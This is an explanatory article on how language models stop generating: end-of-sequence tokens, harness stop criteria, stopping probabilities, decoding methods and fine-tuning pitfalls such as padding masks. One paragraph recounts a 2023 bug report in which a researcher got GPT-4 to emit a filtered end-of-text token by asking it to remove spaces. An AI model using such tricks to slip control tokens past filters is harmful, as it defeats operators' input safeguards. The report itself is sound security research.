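# The end-of-sequence token as a language model's decision to stop

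## How a language model's output comes to an end

A language model is a program that continues a text, such as a question or a half-written essay, by producing one small piece, called a token, at a time. It could continue for as long as a computer kept running it, but usually the model's own output ends the process. Its vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token (EOS), which doesn't stand for any word. When the model produces this token, the software running the model stops generating text.

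EOS therefore has a large effect on the length and cost of an answer. When a model uses tools to work through a task, EOS also helps determine when the model stops, which may be before the task is done or long after further work has become useless.

### Tokens and the generation loop

Language models read and write tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab". Replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string is now three symbols long instead of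 eight, and the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five.

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*. Byte-pair encoding produces 151,643 ordinary tokens, and an ordinary token covers three or four characters of English. The other three are control tokens, which carry information about the structure of a text, and two of them mark endings.

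The model itself has one job. It takes the prefix, meaning the prompt and all text produced so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$, and the bar means "given". Each token depends only on the tokens before it.

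A separate step, called sampling, uses the probabilities to choose a token. The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. It then appends the chosen token to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

The context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once, limits how long the loop can run. Baptista and colleagues give a limit of 4,096 tokens for a Llama 2 model from Meta, and Meta lists 10 million for its later Llama 4 Scout. In Baptista and colleagues' general description, generation continues until the sequence reaches the maximum length, and nothing in the formula ends it sooner. To end earlier, the model needs a token that means "end", and they include "end of text" among the symbols in the starting vocabulary for English.

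### The tokens that mark an ending

These tokens appear in a model's training data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its predictions fit a large body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence. Qwen's developers insert an end-of-document token after each document, so the model learns to predict that token as it learns to predict any other.

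Pretraining yields a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained on a chat format. Meta's *Llama 4* gives an example in which the prompt is the start of an English–French list, with apple and banana translated and cherry left open. The base model supplies "cerise", then translates eleven more fruits, from date to papaya, before the sample breaks off at an untranslated "pear". Someone who wanted only the French for cherry would have had to cut the output off after "cerise".

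Two further stages turn a base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses, formatted as conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers software library, gives an example in which a user writes "Hi there!", the model replies "Nice to meet you!" and the user asks "Can I ask a question?" The sequence begins with a start-of-turn marker, the word "user", a line break, "Hi there!" and an end-of-turn marker. The reply and the question are formatted the same way, with "assistant" in place of "user" for the reply. The software then adds another start-of-turn marker and the word "assistant",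 and passes the whole sequence to the model. Whatever the model produces from there up to its own end-of-turn token is the reply.

Small changes to the markers change what the model writes next. If the software leaves out the final "assistant" opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A developer can also write the first words of a reply and remove the end-of-turn token that would normally follow them. Because a message in the model's input is finished when an end marker follows it, the model then continues the reply mid-sentence.

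The names of these tokens vary. Qwen has an end-of-document token and an end-of-turn token but, strictly speaking, no EOS. Most software frameworks recognise only a token called EOS as a stop signal, so Qwen gives that name to its end-of-turn token. Meta uses an end-of-text token for its base models and an end-of-turn token for its chat models. These tokens all serve the same role, so "EOS" here refers to either kind where the difference does not matter.

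### Why the software has to obey

EOS does not stop generation by itself. The model computes a probability for it as for any other token, and the software can append it to the prefix and run the model again.

*EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from Forgather, a toolkit for training and converting models, explains how the Transformers library stops generation. After each token is sampled, the library compares its number with a list of stop tokens. It can also check the length of the sequence, the time elapsed and whether a given string has appeared. The first test to succeed ends the output. If the list of stop tokens is missing, generation runs to the length limit, even if the model produces EOS many times.

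The list of stop tokens is in a configuration file that training doesn't use, so an engineer can change where a model's output ends by editing one line, without changing the model. Mistakes in that line are common. Forgather describes developers who add chat markers to a base model but leave only the old token on the list. The model then marks the end of its turn, but the software keeps generating text because the new marker isn't on the list.

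A chatbot bug from 2023 shows how such a mismatch can appear to a user. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to write code involving GPT-2's tokenizer, only for the reply to switch to a passage about obesity. The model had produced the end-of-text token in the middle of its answer. Typing the token into the chat did not have this effect, because the system ignored it in user input. Carlini instead got the model to write the token by instructing it to remove spaces.

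The reply continued past that point as though one document had ended and an unrelated one had begun. Carlini guessed that the model had produced an end-of-document token and then started a new document, because the chat software ignored that token and stopped only on a separate end-of-conversation token. OpenAI told him that it was not worried about anyone exploiting the bug.

### Tool calls and the harness

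The harness, the software around the model, has more to do when the model can use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model can only write a request to use a tool. The harness reads the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the prefix and starts the model again.

Meta's *Llama 3.1* illustrates this with a request to check whether 7 is prime. The model writes a short program and ends it with an end-of-message token, which signals that the harness must run the program and pass the output back. The model uses a different token, end-of-turn, only when it is finished.

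With custom tools, however, Llama 3.1 uses the end-of-message token only if the developer has put a certain line in the instructions. Otherwise it closes the tool call with the ordinary end-of-turn token, as Qwen's models do. The harness must then check the preceding text to tell whether the model has finished or is waiting for the tool's result. A turn is everything the model produces, including tool calls, before control returns to the user or whoever set the task, so an "end-of-turn" token after a tool call interrupts the turn without ending it.

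A basic harness can be a loop of about a dozen lines, like the sample in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models. The loop sends the conversation to the model and checks why the output ended. If the model has called a tool, the code runs the tool, appends the result and sends the conversation back to the model. If the output ended for any other reason, the code returns the response as final, so the job ends with the first response that doesn't call a tool.

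### The recorded reasons for stopping

Each response from Claude to a developer's software includes a `stop_reason` field, which records why the output ended. The field has seven possible values.

| Value | What happened | What brought the output to an end |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model completed its response | The model |
| `tool_use` | The model called a tool that the developer's software must run | The model |
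| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a string that the developer had listed in advance | The model's text, under the developer's rule |
| `max_tokens` | The response reached the limit in the request | A limit |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window | A limit |
| `pause_turn` | A loop of tool calls on Anthropic's servers reached its maximum, 10 rounds by default | A limit |
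| `refusal` | A safety classifier blocked the request or the response | A separate system |

Which of these endings reflect a decision by the model depends on what counts as a decision. For describing the mechanics, it is enough to define a decision as a selection among alternatives by a trained policy, the rule that turns a prefix into probabilities and then into a token. At every step the alternatives are all the tokens in the vocabulary, including EOS. A reply of 500 tokens followed by EOS therefore contains 500 selections of other tokens and one selection of EOS. Meta defines the end-of-turn token as showing that the model "has determined that it has finished", which suggests a richer sense of decision than the mechanism requires. Whether ending a response is an act at all is a question for philosophy.

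The stop reasons `end_turn` and `tool_use` both reflect the model's decisions, in the thin sense of the word. Only `end_turn` is a natural stop, in which the model itself ends the turn by emitting EOS. With `tool_use`, the model hands over control but is expected to resume.

A `stop_sequence` ending depends on both the model and the developer, because the model generates the string but the developer chose it as the signal to stop. If the prompt asks the model to write until it outputs "END", as in Anthropic's sample code, the string works much like an improvised EOS. If the string happens to appear in the middle of an explanation, the software cuts the explanation short.

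The three limits produce cutoffs, which are endings imposed from outside the model. When a response hits a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model has selected something other than EOS 1,024 times in a row, but the cutoff doesn't show how close it was to finishing. A cutoff can fall anywhere, even partway through a tool call, in which case the developer has to resend the request with a higher limit.

The value `refusal` comes from safety classifiers, which are separate from the model and screen requests and responses for matters such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can stop the model before it has written anything, as in the sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which records zero output tokens. They can also cut off a response partway, in which case developers should discard the partial text. If the model declines in its own words and then stops, the value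 would be `end_turn`.

The equivalent field in OpenAI's *Chat* uses the same value, `stop`, for natural stops and stop sequences, so anyone counting natural stops from those records would also need to know whether the developer had set any stop sequences.

The stop reason `end_turn` shows that the model ended its turn, but the response may still be empty. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content, typically just after a tool result. Anthropic traces some of these cases to developers who add a line of text after every tool result. Claude follows the pattern and ends its turn where the user's text would come next. Sending the empty response back does not help, because it adds nothing to the prefix that makes continuing more likely. As a last resort, Anthropic suggests adding a new user message that reads "Please continue".

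## The probability of stopping at each token

To arrive at its probabilities for the next token, a language model gives every token in the vocabulary, EOS included, a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, then

$$p(\text{EOS} \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{EOS}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The stopping probability at each token is the softmax probability of EOS, which is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of every token's score. It therefore depends on the scores of the other tokens as well as on the score of EOS. In a vocabulary of three tokens, where EOS has a score of 2 and two words have scores of 3 and 1, the stopping probability is 24%. If the higher-scoring word's score drops to 1, the stopping probability rises to 58%, though the score of EOS hasn't changed.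 A high stopping probability can therefore mean that an ending fits the text well, or only that none of the possible continuations does.

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, so EOS has some probability at every step, even in the middle of a word.

### What the stopping probability measures

Multiplying the probabilities of a run of ordinary tokens gives the probability that a text begins with those tokens. To get the probability that the text consists of those tokens and nothing more, the product needs one further factor, the probability of EOS at the end:

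$$P(\text{text is exactly } x) = P(\text{text begins with } x) \times p(\text{EOS} \mid x)$$

Dividing both sides by the probability of the beginning gives

$$p(\text{EOS} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{text is exactly } x)}{P(\text{text begins with } x)}$$

The stopping probability is thus the probability that the text is exactly this prefix, given that it begins with this prefix.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which "The" has a probability of 0.04 as the first word, "best" has a probability of 0.13 after "The", and EOS has a probability of 0.22 after "The best". The probability that a text begins with "The best" is then 0.04 × 0.13 = 0.0052. Of the texts that begin this way, 22% end there, so the probability that a text consists of only those two words is 0.0052 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

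The derivation also works in the other direction. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) starts from probabilities for whole texts and derives the stopping probability as the same ratio. Any assignment of probabilities to finite texts therefore implies a stopping probability after every prefix that can occur.

In a chat, the user's message is a fixed part of the prefix, so a stopping probability of 90% means that, under the model's distribution, 90% of replies to that message with the same beginning end at this point. The probability indicates whether the task is done only to the extent that training has linked ending a reply to finishing the task.

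### From stopping probabilities to lengths

Let $s_t$ be the stopping probability at step $t$ for an output that has not ended earlier. Different outputs have different prefixes at that step, so $s_t$ is an average over the possible prefixes, weighted by how probable each one is. An output ends at step $t$ if it does not end at any earlier step and then does:

$$P(\text{ends at step } t) = s_t \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} (1 - s_i)$$

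Each factor $(1 - s_i)$ is the probability that the model does not stop at step $i$. The product of the first $t$ factors is the share of outputs that have not ended after $t$ steps.

Suppose the stopping probability is 0.01 at every step. The mean length is then 1/0.01 = 100 tokens, counting EOS itself. The median is only 69 tokens ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$) because a few very long outputs pull up the mean. About 5% of outputs pass 300 tokens ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$), and nearly 10% end within the first ten. Lowering the stopping probability to 0.005 at every step would double the mean length to 200 tokens.

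Texts rarely end in the middle of a sentence, so the probability of stopping varies from token to token. If every sentence were 20 tokens long, with a stopping probability of 20% after each sentence and almost zero elsewhere, the mean length would still be about 100 tokens. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) plotted the stopping probability of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, along passages from Wikipedia. The probability rose where the text could have ended, such as after full stops, and fell again when the text continued.

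### When an output can go on forever

It might seem that an output must end eventually if it has some chance of ending at every step. That is not so if the chance shrinks too fast. Suppose the stopping probability at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, which gives 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. Most of the terms in the product of "not yet" factors cancel, leaving

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \left(1 - \frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

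After one step, 75% of outputs are still running. After ten steps about 55% are, and after a hundred steps 50.5%. The share approaches one half but never falls below it, so half of all outputs never end.

Du and colleagues show that generation ends with probability 1 if and only if the stopping probability $s_t$ equals 1 at some step or the sum $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + \dots$ is infinite. If $s_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, the sum is about 0.64, so there is a chance that generation never ends. If $s_t = 1/(t+1)$, which shrinks towards zero more slowly, the sum is infinite. The share of outputs still running after $t$ steps is then $1/(t+1)$, which falls to zero, so generation ends with probability 1. The mean length is still infinite, because the rare long outputs are so long.

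Du and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, always satisfies the condition if it has a fixed number of layers and the software samples from its full probability distribution. The scores of such a model stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, so the stopping probability never falls below some fixed minimum above zero, and adding that minimum at every step gives an infinite sum. This guarantees little in practice, because the minimum could be one in a billion. The mean length could then be as high as a billion tokens, and the context window would run out first.

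### How the choice of token affects stopping

The proof for transformers assumes plain sampling, which draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Other decoding methods, which choose tokens differently, can change when an output ends or prevent it from ending.

Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, so it stops only when EOS is more probable than every other token. If EOS has a constant probability of 1%, plain sampling produces an average of 100 tokens, but greedy selection never stops if some other token always has a probability above 1%.

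Temperature divides all the scores before the softmax. Suppose EOS has a probability of 20% and one other token has the remaining 80%, a ratio of 1 to 4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio to 1 to 16, and the stopping probability drops to about 6%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, 1 to 2, and the stopping probability rises to 33%. If EOS is instead the more likely token, at 60% against 40%, the lower temperature raises its probability to 69%. Very high temperatures push all tokens towards equal probability, which in a vocabulary of 150,000 leaves EOS with almost none.

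Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before drawing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. If EOS is not among the tokens kept, its probability at that step becomes zero.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that dropping low-probability tokens during decoding can make output endless even when plain sampling from the same model would always end. They constructed a model in which EOS is always the least probable token but its probability never falls below a fixed floor. Plain sampling eventually picks EOS, but a method that drops even just the lowest-ranked token removes EOS at every step, so the output never ends.

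The same thing happens in trained models, though not every time. Welleck and colleagues used a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Under greedy selection, about 12% of its outputs reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under plain sampling, none did. With a version of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia, 38% of greedy outputs reached a limit of 500 tokens. In a similar test by Choi and colleagues, 27% of GPT-2's greedy outputs passed 1,000 tokens, as did 25% with a tight nucleus threshold. With sampling from the two most probable tokens, the rate was zero to the precision they report.

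Many of these outputs repeated a phrase in a loop. Loops became less common as chat models improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted an output as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy selection, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its outputs, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones.

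Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops partly to steps that are hard to learn. For example, in the training data, the correct next step might follow 70% of the time and a restatement of an earlier fact 30% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. The restatement keeps its 30%, so greedy selection chooses it each time the situation recurs. A phrase that has already appeared many times also becomes more probable, which reinforces the loop. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, but the small model's outputs were still longer than the larger model's, so the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

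### Models that must terminate

For truncated sampling, Welleck and colleagues proposed keeping EOS among the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. They proved that generation then terminates whenever the model's scores are bounded. This change doesn't help greedy selection, so they also designed a self-terminating model, whose stopping probability can only rise from one step to the next and approaches 1. In their GPT-2 test, this model cut the share of outputs reaching the length limit from 38% to zero but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 27.3.

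Choi and colleagues traced the loss to the steady rise. Suppose the training data contain "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy" the stopping probability should be substantial, but once the comma appears it should fall sharply, and a stopping probability that only rises can't do that. They replaced the steady rise with a rising floor:

$$s_t = f_t + (1 - f_t)\,\sigma_t, \qquad f_t = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^t$$

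The floor $f_t$ rises slowly towards 1 at a rate set by the small constant $\varepsilon$. The model computes $\sigma_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the prefix, so the stopping probability can rise or fall between the floor and 1. Termination is certain because the floor eventually passes one half, after which EOS is always the most probable token.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001, GPT-2's perplexity was 20.69, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.72. But the floor on the probability of stopping reaches one half only after about 69,000 tokens, far more than the 1,024 GPT-2 can handle. The guarantee had little effect within 1,000 tokens, as 23% of greedy outputs still ran past that length, compared with 27% for the ordinary model. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 cut the figure to 7% but worsened perplexity to 21.63.

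### Forcing or forbidding the stop token

Software can also change the score of EOS directly. To enforce a minimum length, it sets the probability of EOS to zero until the output reaches that length, which redistributes that probability among the other tokens. In the example with a constant stopping probability of 0.01, banning EOS for the first 50 steps raises the mean length from 100 to 150.

A gentler method is to add a fixed amount to the score of EOS at every step. Adding 1 multiplies the odds of stopping by $e$, about 2.7. In the same example this cuts the mean length to 37 tokens, and subtracting 1 raises it to 270.

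In reasoning models, software can also suppress or insert the end-of-thinking token, which marks the end of the working and the start of the answer, not the end of the turn. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called this technique budget forcing in *s1*. To shorten the working, the software inserts the token and the model answers from the working so far, which saves tokens if more working would not have changed the answer. To lengthen the working, the software blocks the token and appends the word "Wait". In one of their examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to finish. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

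Muennighoff and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on 1,000 worked solutions. Budget forcing raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The improvement levelled off when the software blocked the token six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into a loop.

The appended word mattered more than the blocking. When the software blocked the token twice and added nothing, the AIME score stayed at 50%, and scores on two other tests fell by more than two percentage points each. With "Wait" added, the AIME score rose to 53.3% and neither of the other scores fell. If the software only blocks the token, the model must continue from a point where stopping was most probable, and the extra text may not be useful. Adding "Wait" gives the model a prefix that a correction would naturally follow. *Learning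 a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced the word with a specially trained token. This token produced larger gains where "Wait" already helped and no significant gain elsewhere.

Continuing for too long can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly blocked the end-of-thinking token in three smaller reasoning models. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at around 16,000. They found that answers became more varied as the reasoning grew longer. They suggest that some extra variety helps a model that would otherwise keep giving the same wrong answer, but too much makes it less likely to give the right one. If so, part of the early gain came from more varied guesses rather than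 better reasoning.

### Why the most probable output is often empty

Greedy selection picks the most probable next token at each step. Searching instead for the most probable whole output favours short outputs, because each additional token multiplies the output's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a particular 20-token text has a probability of just under one in a million. An empty output, where EOS is the first token, would be more probable than that text even if its probability were only one in a million.

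This turned out to be common in machine translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) examined a transformer that translated English into German. Translation systems normally used beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it. Adding tokens never raises a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

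Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy selection and beam search never produced an empty translation, and their results were good because they failed to find the most probable translation. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still much too short. They concluded that the model had a built-in bias towards short outputs.

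Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute the problem to the search instead. A translation model spreads its probability over so many possible sentences that even the most probable one may be very rare. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each input in several language pairs. For sentences held out of the training data, the distinct translations in those samples together covered, on average, only 16.4% to 57.8% of the model's probability. Empty translations were infrequent. The samples were fairly close in length to human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones.

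Even a perfectly trained model can have an empty output as its most probable one. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) illustrates this with a paper that has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Suppose one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. Each bad text then has a probability of $10^{-13}$, far higher than that of any good abstract. Yet a model that matched the data exactly would produce a bad text only once in a trillion samples. The same reasoning explains why long sentences fared worst in translation. Longer sentences have many more acceptable translations, so as length increases, the probability of each translation falls much faster than the probability of an empty output.

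An empty output being the most probable one does not prove that a model is faulty. Model quality probably still matters, since a larger and better translation system in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests gave the empty translation the highest probability for only 25.8% of sentences.

The pattern also appears in general-purpose language models. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of Meta's LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions. The response was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the exceptions were requests for a fact with a single answer. The most probable response was empty for 16% of the instructions with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of the model that other developers had fine-tuned on complete responses.

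## How training on text teaches a model where to stop

In both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model learns when to stop from where EOS occurs in the training text. For example, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on complete responses made an empty reply far less likely to be the model's most probable output, without any rule about length.

### One ending against hundreds of continuations

At each position in a training text, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It then computes a loss, which is larger when the model gave that token a low probability, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a tool that many developers use for supervised fine-tuning, gives it as

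$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. EOS affects every term of this sum, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1. Where the text ends, the loss falls as the stopping probability rises. Everywhere else, any probability on EOS is probability that the actual next token does not get, so the loss falls as the stopping probability falls. If the stopping probability at a position is $s$, training pushes the score of EOS up with a strength of $1 - s$ where the text ends and down with a strength of $s$ where it continues.

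A reply of 500 tokens followed by EOS therefore contains one example of stopping and 500 examples of not stopping. Suppose a model could not tell one position from another and gave EOS the same probability $s$ at all of them. The part of its loss that concerns stopping would be

$$-\log s - 500 \log(1 - s)$$

which is lowest at $s = 1/501$, or about 0.2%. At that value the single upward push has a strength of 500/501, and the 500 downward pushes have a strength of 1/501 each, so they balance exactly.

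The imbalance alone does not make a model's outputs too long. With a constant stopping probability of 1/501, outputs would have the right length on average, but they would end at random points, and about 18% would end within the first 100 tokens. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn which positions are endings. If the reply consists of 25 sentences of 20 tokens each, a model that can recognise the end of a sentence but not the end of the reply does best by giving EOS a probability of 4% after each sentence. That lowers the stopping part of the loss from 7.2 to 4.2. A model that gives EOS a probability of 90% at the real ending and 0.1% after each of the other sentences lowers it to 0.13.

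Often the same words end one training reply and continue in another. If ten training replies begin with "Yes." and four of them end there, the loss is lowest when the model gives stopping after "Yes." a probability of 40%. The loss depends only on where the writers of the training text stopped, whether or not they had finished the task.

### Document ends and turn ends

In pretraining, the end-of-document token comes after a whole document. Many documents, such as forum threads and interviews, have several speakers, and when one finishes an answer, the next token usually belongs to someone else's question or comment. Pretraining therefore lowers the probability of the end-of-document token after an answer in the middle of a conversation. After answering a user's question, a base model may go on to write the user's next message, because such a document would continue that way. Llama 4's base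 model kept translating fruits after "cerise" for the same reason.

In supervised fine-tuning, every assistant message ends with an end-of-turn token, so the model trains on examples of stopping when an answer is complete and it is the user's turn. This must be the same token that the software later stops on, so Hugging Face tells developers who fine-tune one Qwen base model to set the EOS token to the end-of-turn token. A function described in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* makes a similar adjustment automatically when it copies a chat format from one model to another.

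Developers also choose which tokens count towards the loss. By default, the Hugging Face tool counts every token of a conversation, including the user's messages. A model trained this way learns to produce an end-of-turn token after its answer and then to write a plausible user message. Users do not see that message because the software stops generating at the end-of-turn token. Developers can instead restrict the loss to the assistant's messages, which requires a chat template that marks them. The marked span must include the end-of-turn token, or the model will not learn where to end its answers.

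Long examples can lose their endings too. By default, the tool keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of any longer example. A 1,500-token conversation therefore loses its final EOS but still trains the model to continue at about a thousand positions. Developers who want a model to finish long answers properly have to raise the limit.

### When padding hides the ending

A more common fault comes from padding. Training software processes several examples at once, and they usually have to be the same length, so it fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. Predicting padding would teach the model nothing useful, so the software masks it, which means leaving those positions out of the loss. In the Transformers library, according to Hugging Face's *Data Collator*, the component that assembles a batch copies the input tokens to use as the correct answers. In that copy, it replaces each padding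 token with −100 so the loss ignores that position.

Many models have no padding token, so developers often use EOS instead. If the software masks every EOS as padding, it also masks the real one at the end of each example. For example, a batch might contain a 500-token reply and a 300-token reply, each followed by EOS. The software pads the shorter one with 200 more EOS tokens, then masks all 202. Only the 800 reply tokens remain in the loss, so the batch trains the model only to continue.

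An earlier version of Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer* documentation warned developers to keep the padding and EOS tokens different, because otherwise the model might not predict EOS properly. Yet *Causal language modeling*, an introductory Hugging Face guide, tells readers to use EOS as the padding token with the component that does the masking. The guide's own example avoids this problem because it cuts the text into blocks of exactly 128 tokens and needs no padding. A reader who copied the two lines of code that set this up, and trained on chat replies of different lengths, would mask the EOS token at the end of every reply.

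The resulting model may write until it reaches the token limit, but not always. In *PAD token set to EOS*, Hugging Face user PereLluis13 pointed out that one set of training recipes had this fault, and that a model trained with them still seemed able to end its turns. This may be because masking the ending from the loss stops training from raising the probability of EOS there, but doesn't make training lower it. At other positions, training lowers the probability of EOS only weakly if it is already close to zero. A model that tended to stop in the right places before fine-tuning could therefore continue to do so, but a base model that has never used the end-of-turn token has no such tendency to keep.

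The simplest remedy is a separate padding token. A contributor to the forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* offered code that includes the first EOS of each example in the loss and masks the rest. Including all of them would create a different problem, because most would directly follow another EOS. The current version of Hugging Face's tool still pads with EOS when a model has no padding token. Its documentation describes masking the padding positions, which would leave the real EOS unmasked as long as the software identifies those positions by where the example ends, not by which token they hold.

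### Training without an end token

A model that never sees EOS in training can't end its own output, but it might be better at the rest of the task. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. They trained pairs of small networks on the same data, but only one network in each pair saw EOS at the end of each example. They tested both on sequences longer than any in training. To separate what a network wrote from when it stopped, they blocked EOS and ended each output at the correct length.

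One task used sequences of two kinds of brackets, nested up to a fixed depth. Whenever a bracket can close, only one kind of closing bracket is correct, so the network has to track which brackets are open. Newman and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if more than 80% of the probability on closing brackets went to the right one, and averaged the results over the distances between opening and closing brackets. With brackets nested up to four deep, the networks were trained on sequences of 88 to 116 tokens and tested on sequences of about 1,000. The network trained with EOS scored 60%, and the one trained without it scored 86%. At a depth of six, the scores were 68% and 98%.

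When a network's hidden states, the internal numbers it carries from one token to the next, were plotted in two dimensions, the points formed clusters that corresponded to which brackets were open. In the network trained with EOS, the points also moved from one side of each cluster to the other as the sequence went on, as if the network were tracking its position. Past the longest training length, the points gathered at the far tips of the clusters or left them, and predictions got worse. The network trained without EOS showed much less of this drift.

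The design of the bracket task probably encouraged networks to count tokens. The brackets balance many times within a sequence, but every training sequence was long, so EOS appeared only after many tokens. A network could not predict EOS well without tracking length. Real documents and replies vary much more in length, and their content gives better clues to where they end.

The second task, SCAN, turns instructions into actions for an imaginary robot. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". The networks trained on outputs of up to 22 actions and then had to produce up to 48. The third task was translation from German to English, which the researchers scored with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation. The translation results below come from networks that trained on sentences shorter than 15 tokens and translated longer ones.

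| Task and network | Trained with EOS and free to stop | Trained with EOS, length imposed | Trained without EOS, length imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, recurrent network | 16% correct | 18% | 61% |
| SCAN, transformer | 0% correct | 53% | 58% |
| Translation, recurrent network | 7.2 BLEU | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Translation, transformer | 5.2 BLEU | 10.4 | 11.7 |

Only the recurrent network on SCAN gained much from training without EOS, apparently because of how training with EOS affected its hidden states. In the version trained with EOS, the hidden states stayed in one cluster once EOS became the most probable token, even though the software blocked EOS and forced the network to continue. The network then tended to repeat its last action or produce irrelevant ones. The task was also hard partly because about 80% of the test instructions followed a pattern missing from the training data. When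 the researchers raised the training limit to 26 actions, which added that pattern, the scores rose to 71% with EOS and 83% without it.

In the other three rows, imposing the right length accounted for most of the difference, so those networks' main fault was stopping too early. Across all the translation tests on longer sentences, leaving EOS out of training changed the score by between −0.2 and +1.3 BLEU, with no consistent benefit. Newman and colleagues suggest that natural sentences contain other clues to length, which the networks pick up with or without EOS.

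They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden states whether a bracket sequence could end at a given point. On the long sequences at a depth of six, it was right 100% of the time for the network trained without EOS and 95% of the time for the one trained with it. So the first network could hold the information needed for stopping without any training on when to stop.

### Captions that are too short or too long

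Image captioning shows how the same loss can produce opposite faults. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, studied three models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The language models could write long texts, but after fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of photographs with short captions, they wrote only about ten words per image. The researchers argue that every training caption has an EOS after only a few words, which biases the model towards stopping early. They draw on Newman and colleagues and on work in machine translation by Kulikov and colleagues, who found that treating EOS like any other token gives short outputs too much probability.

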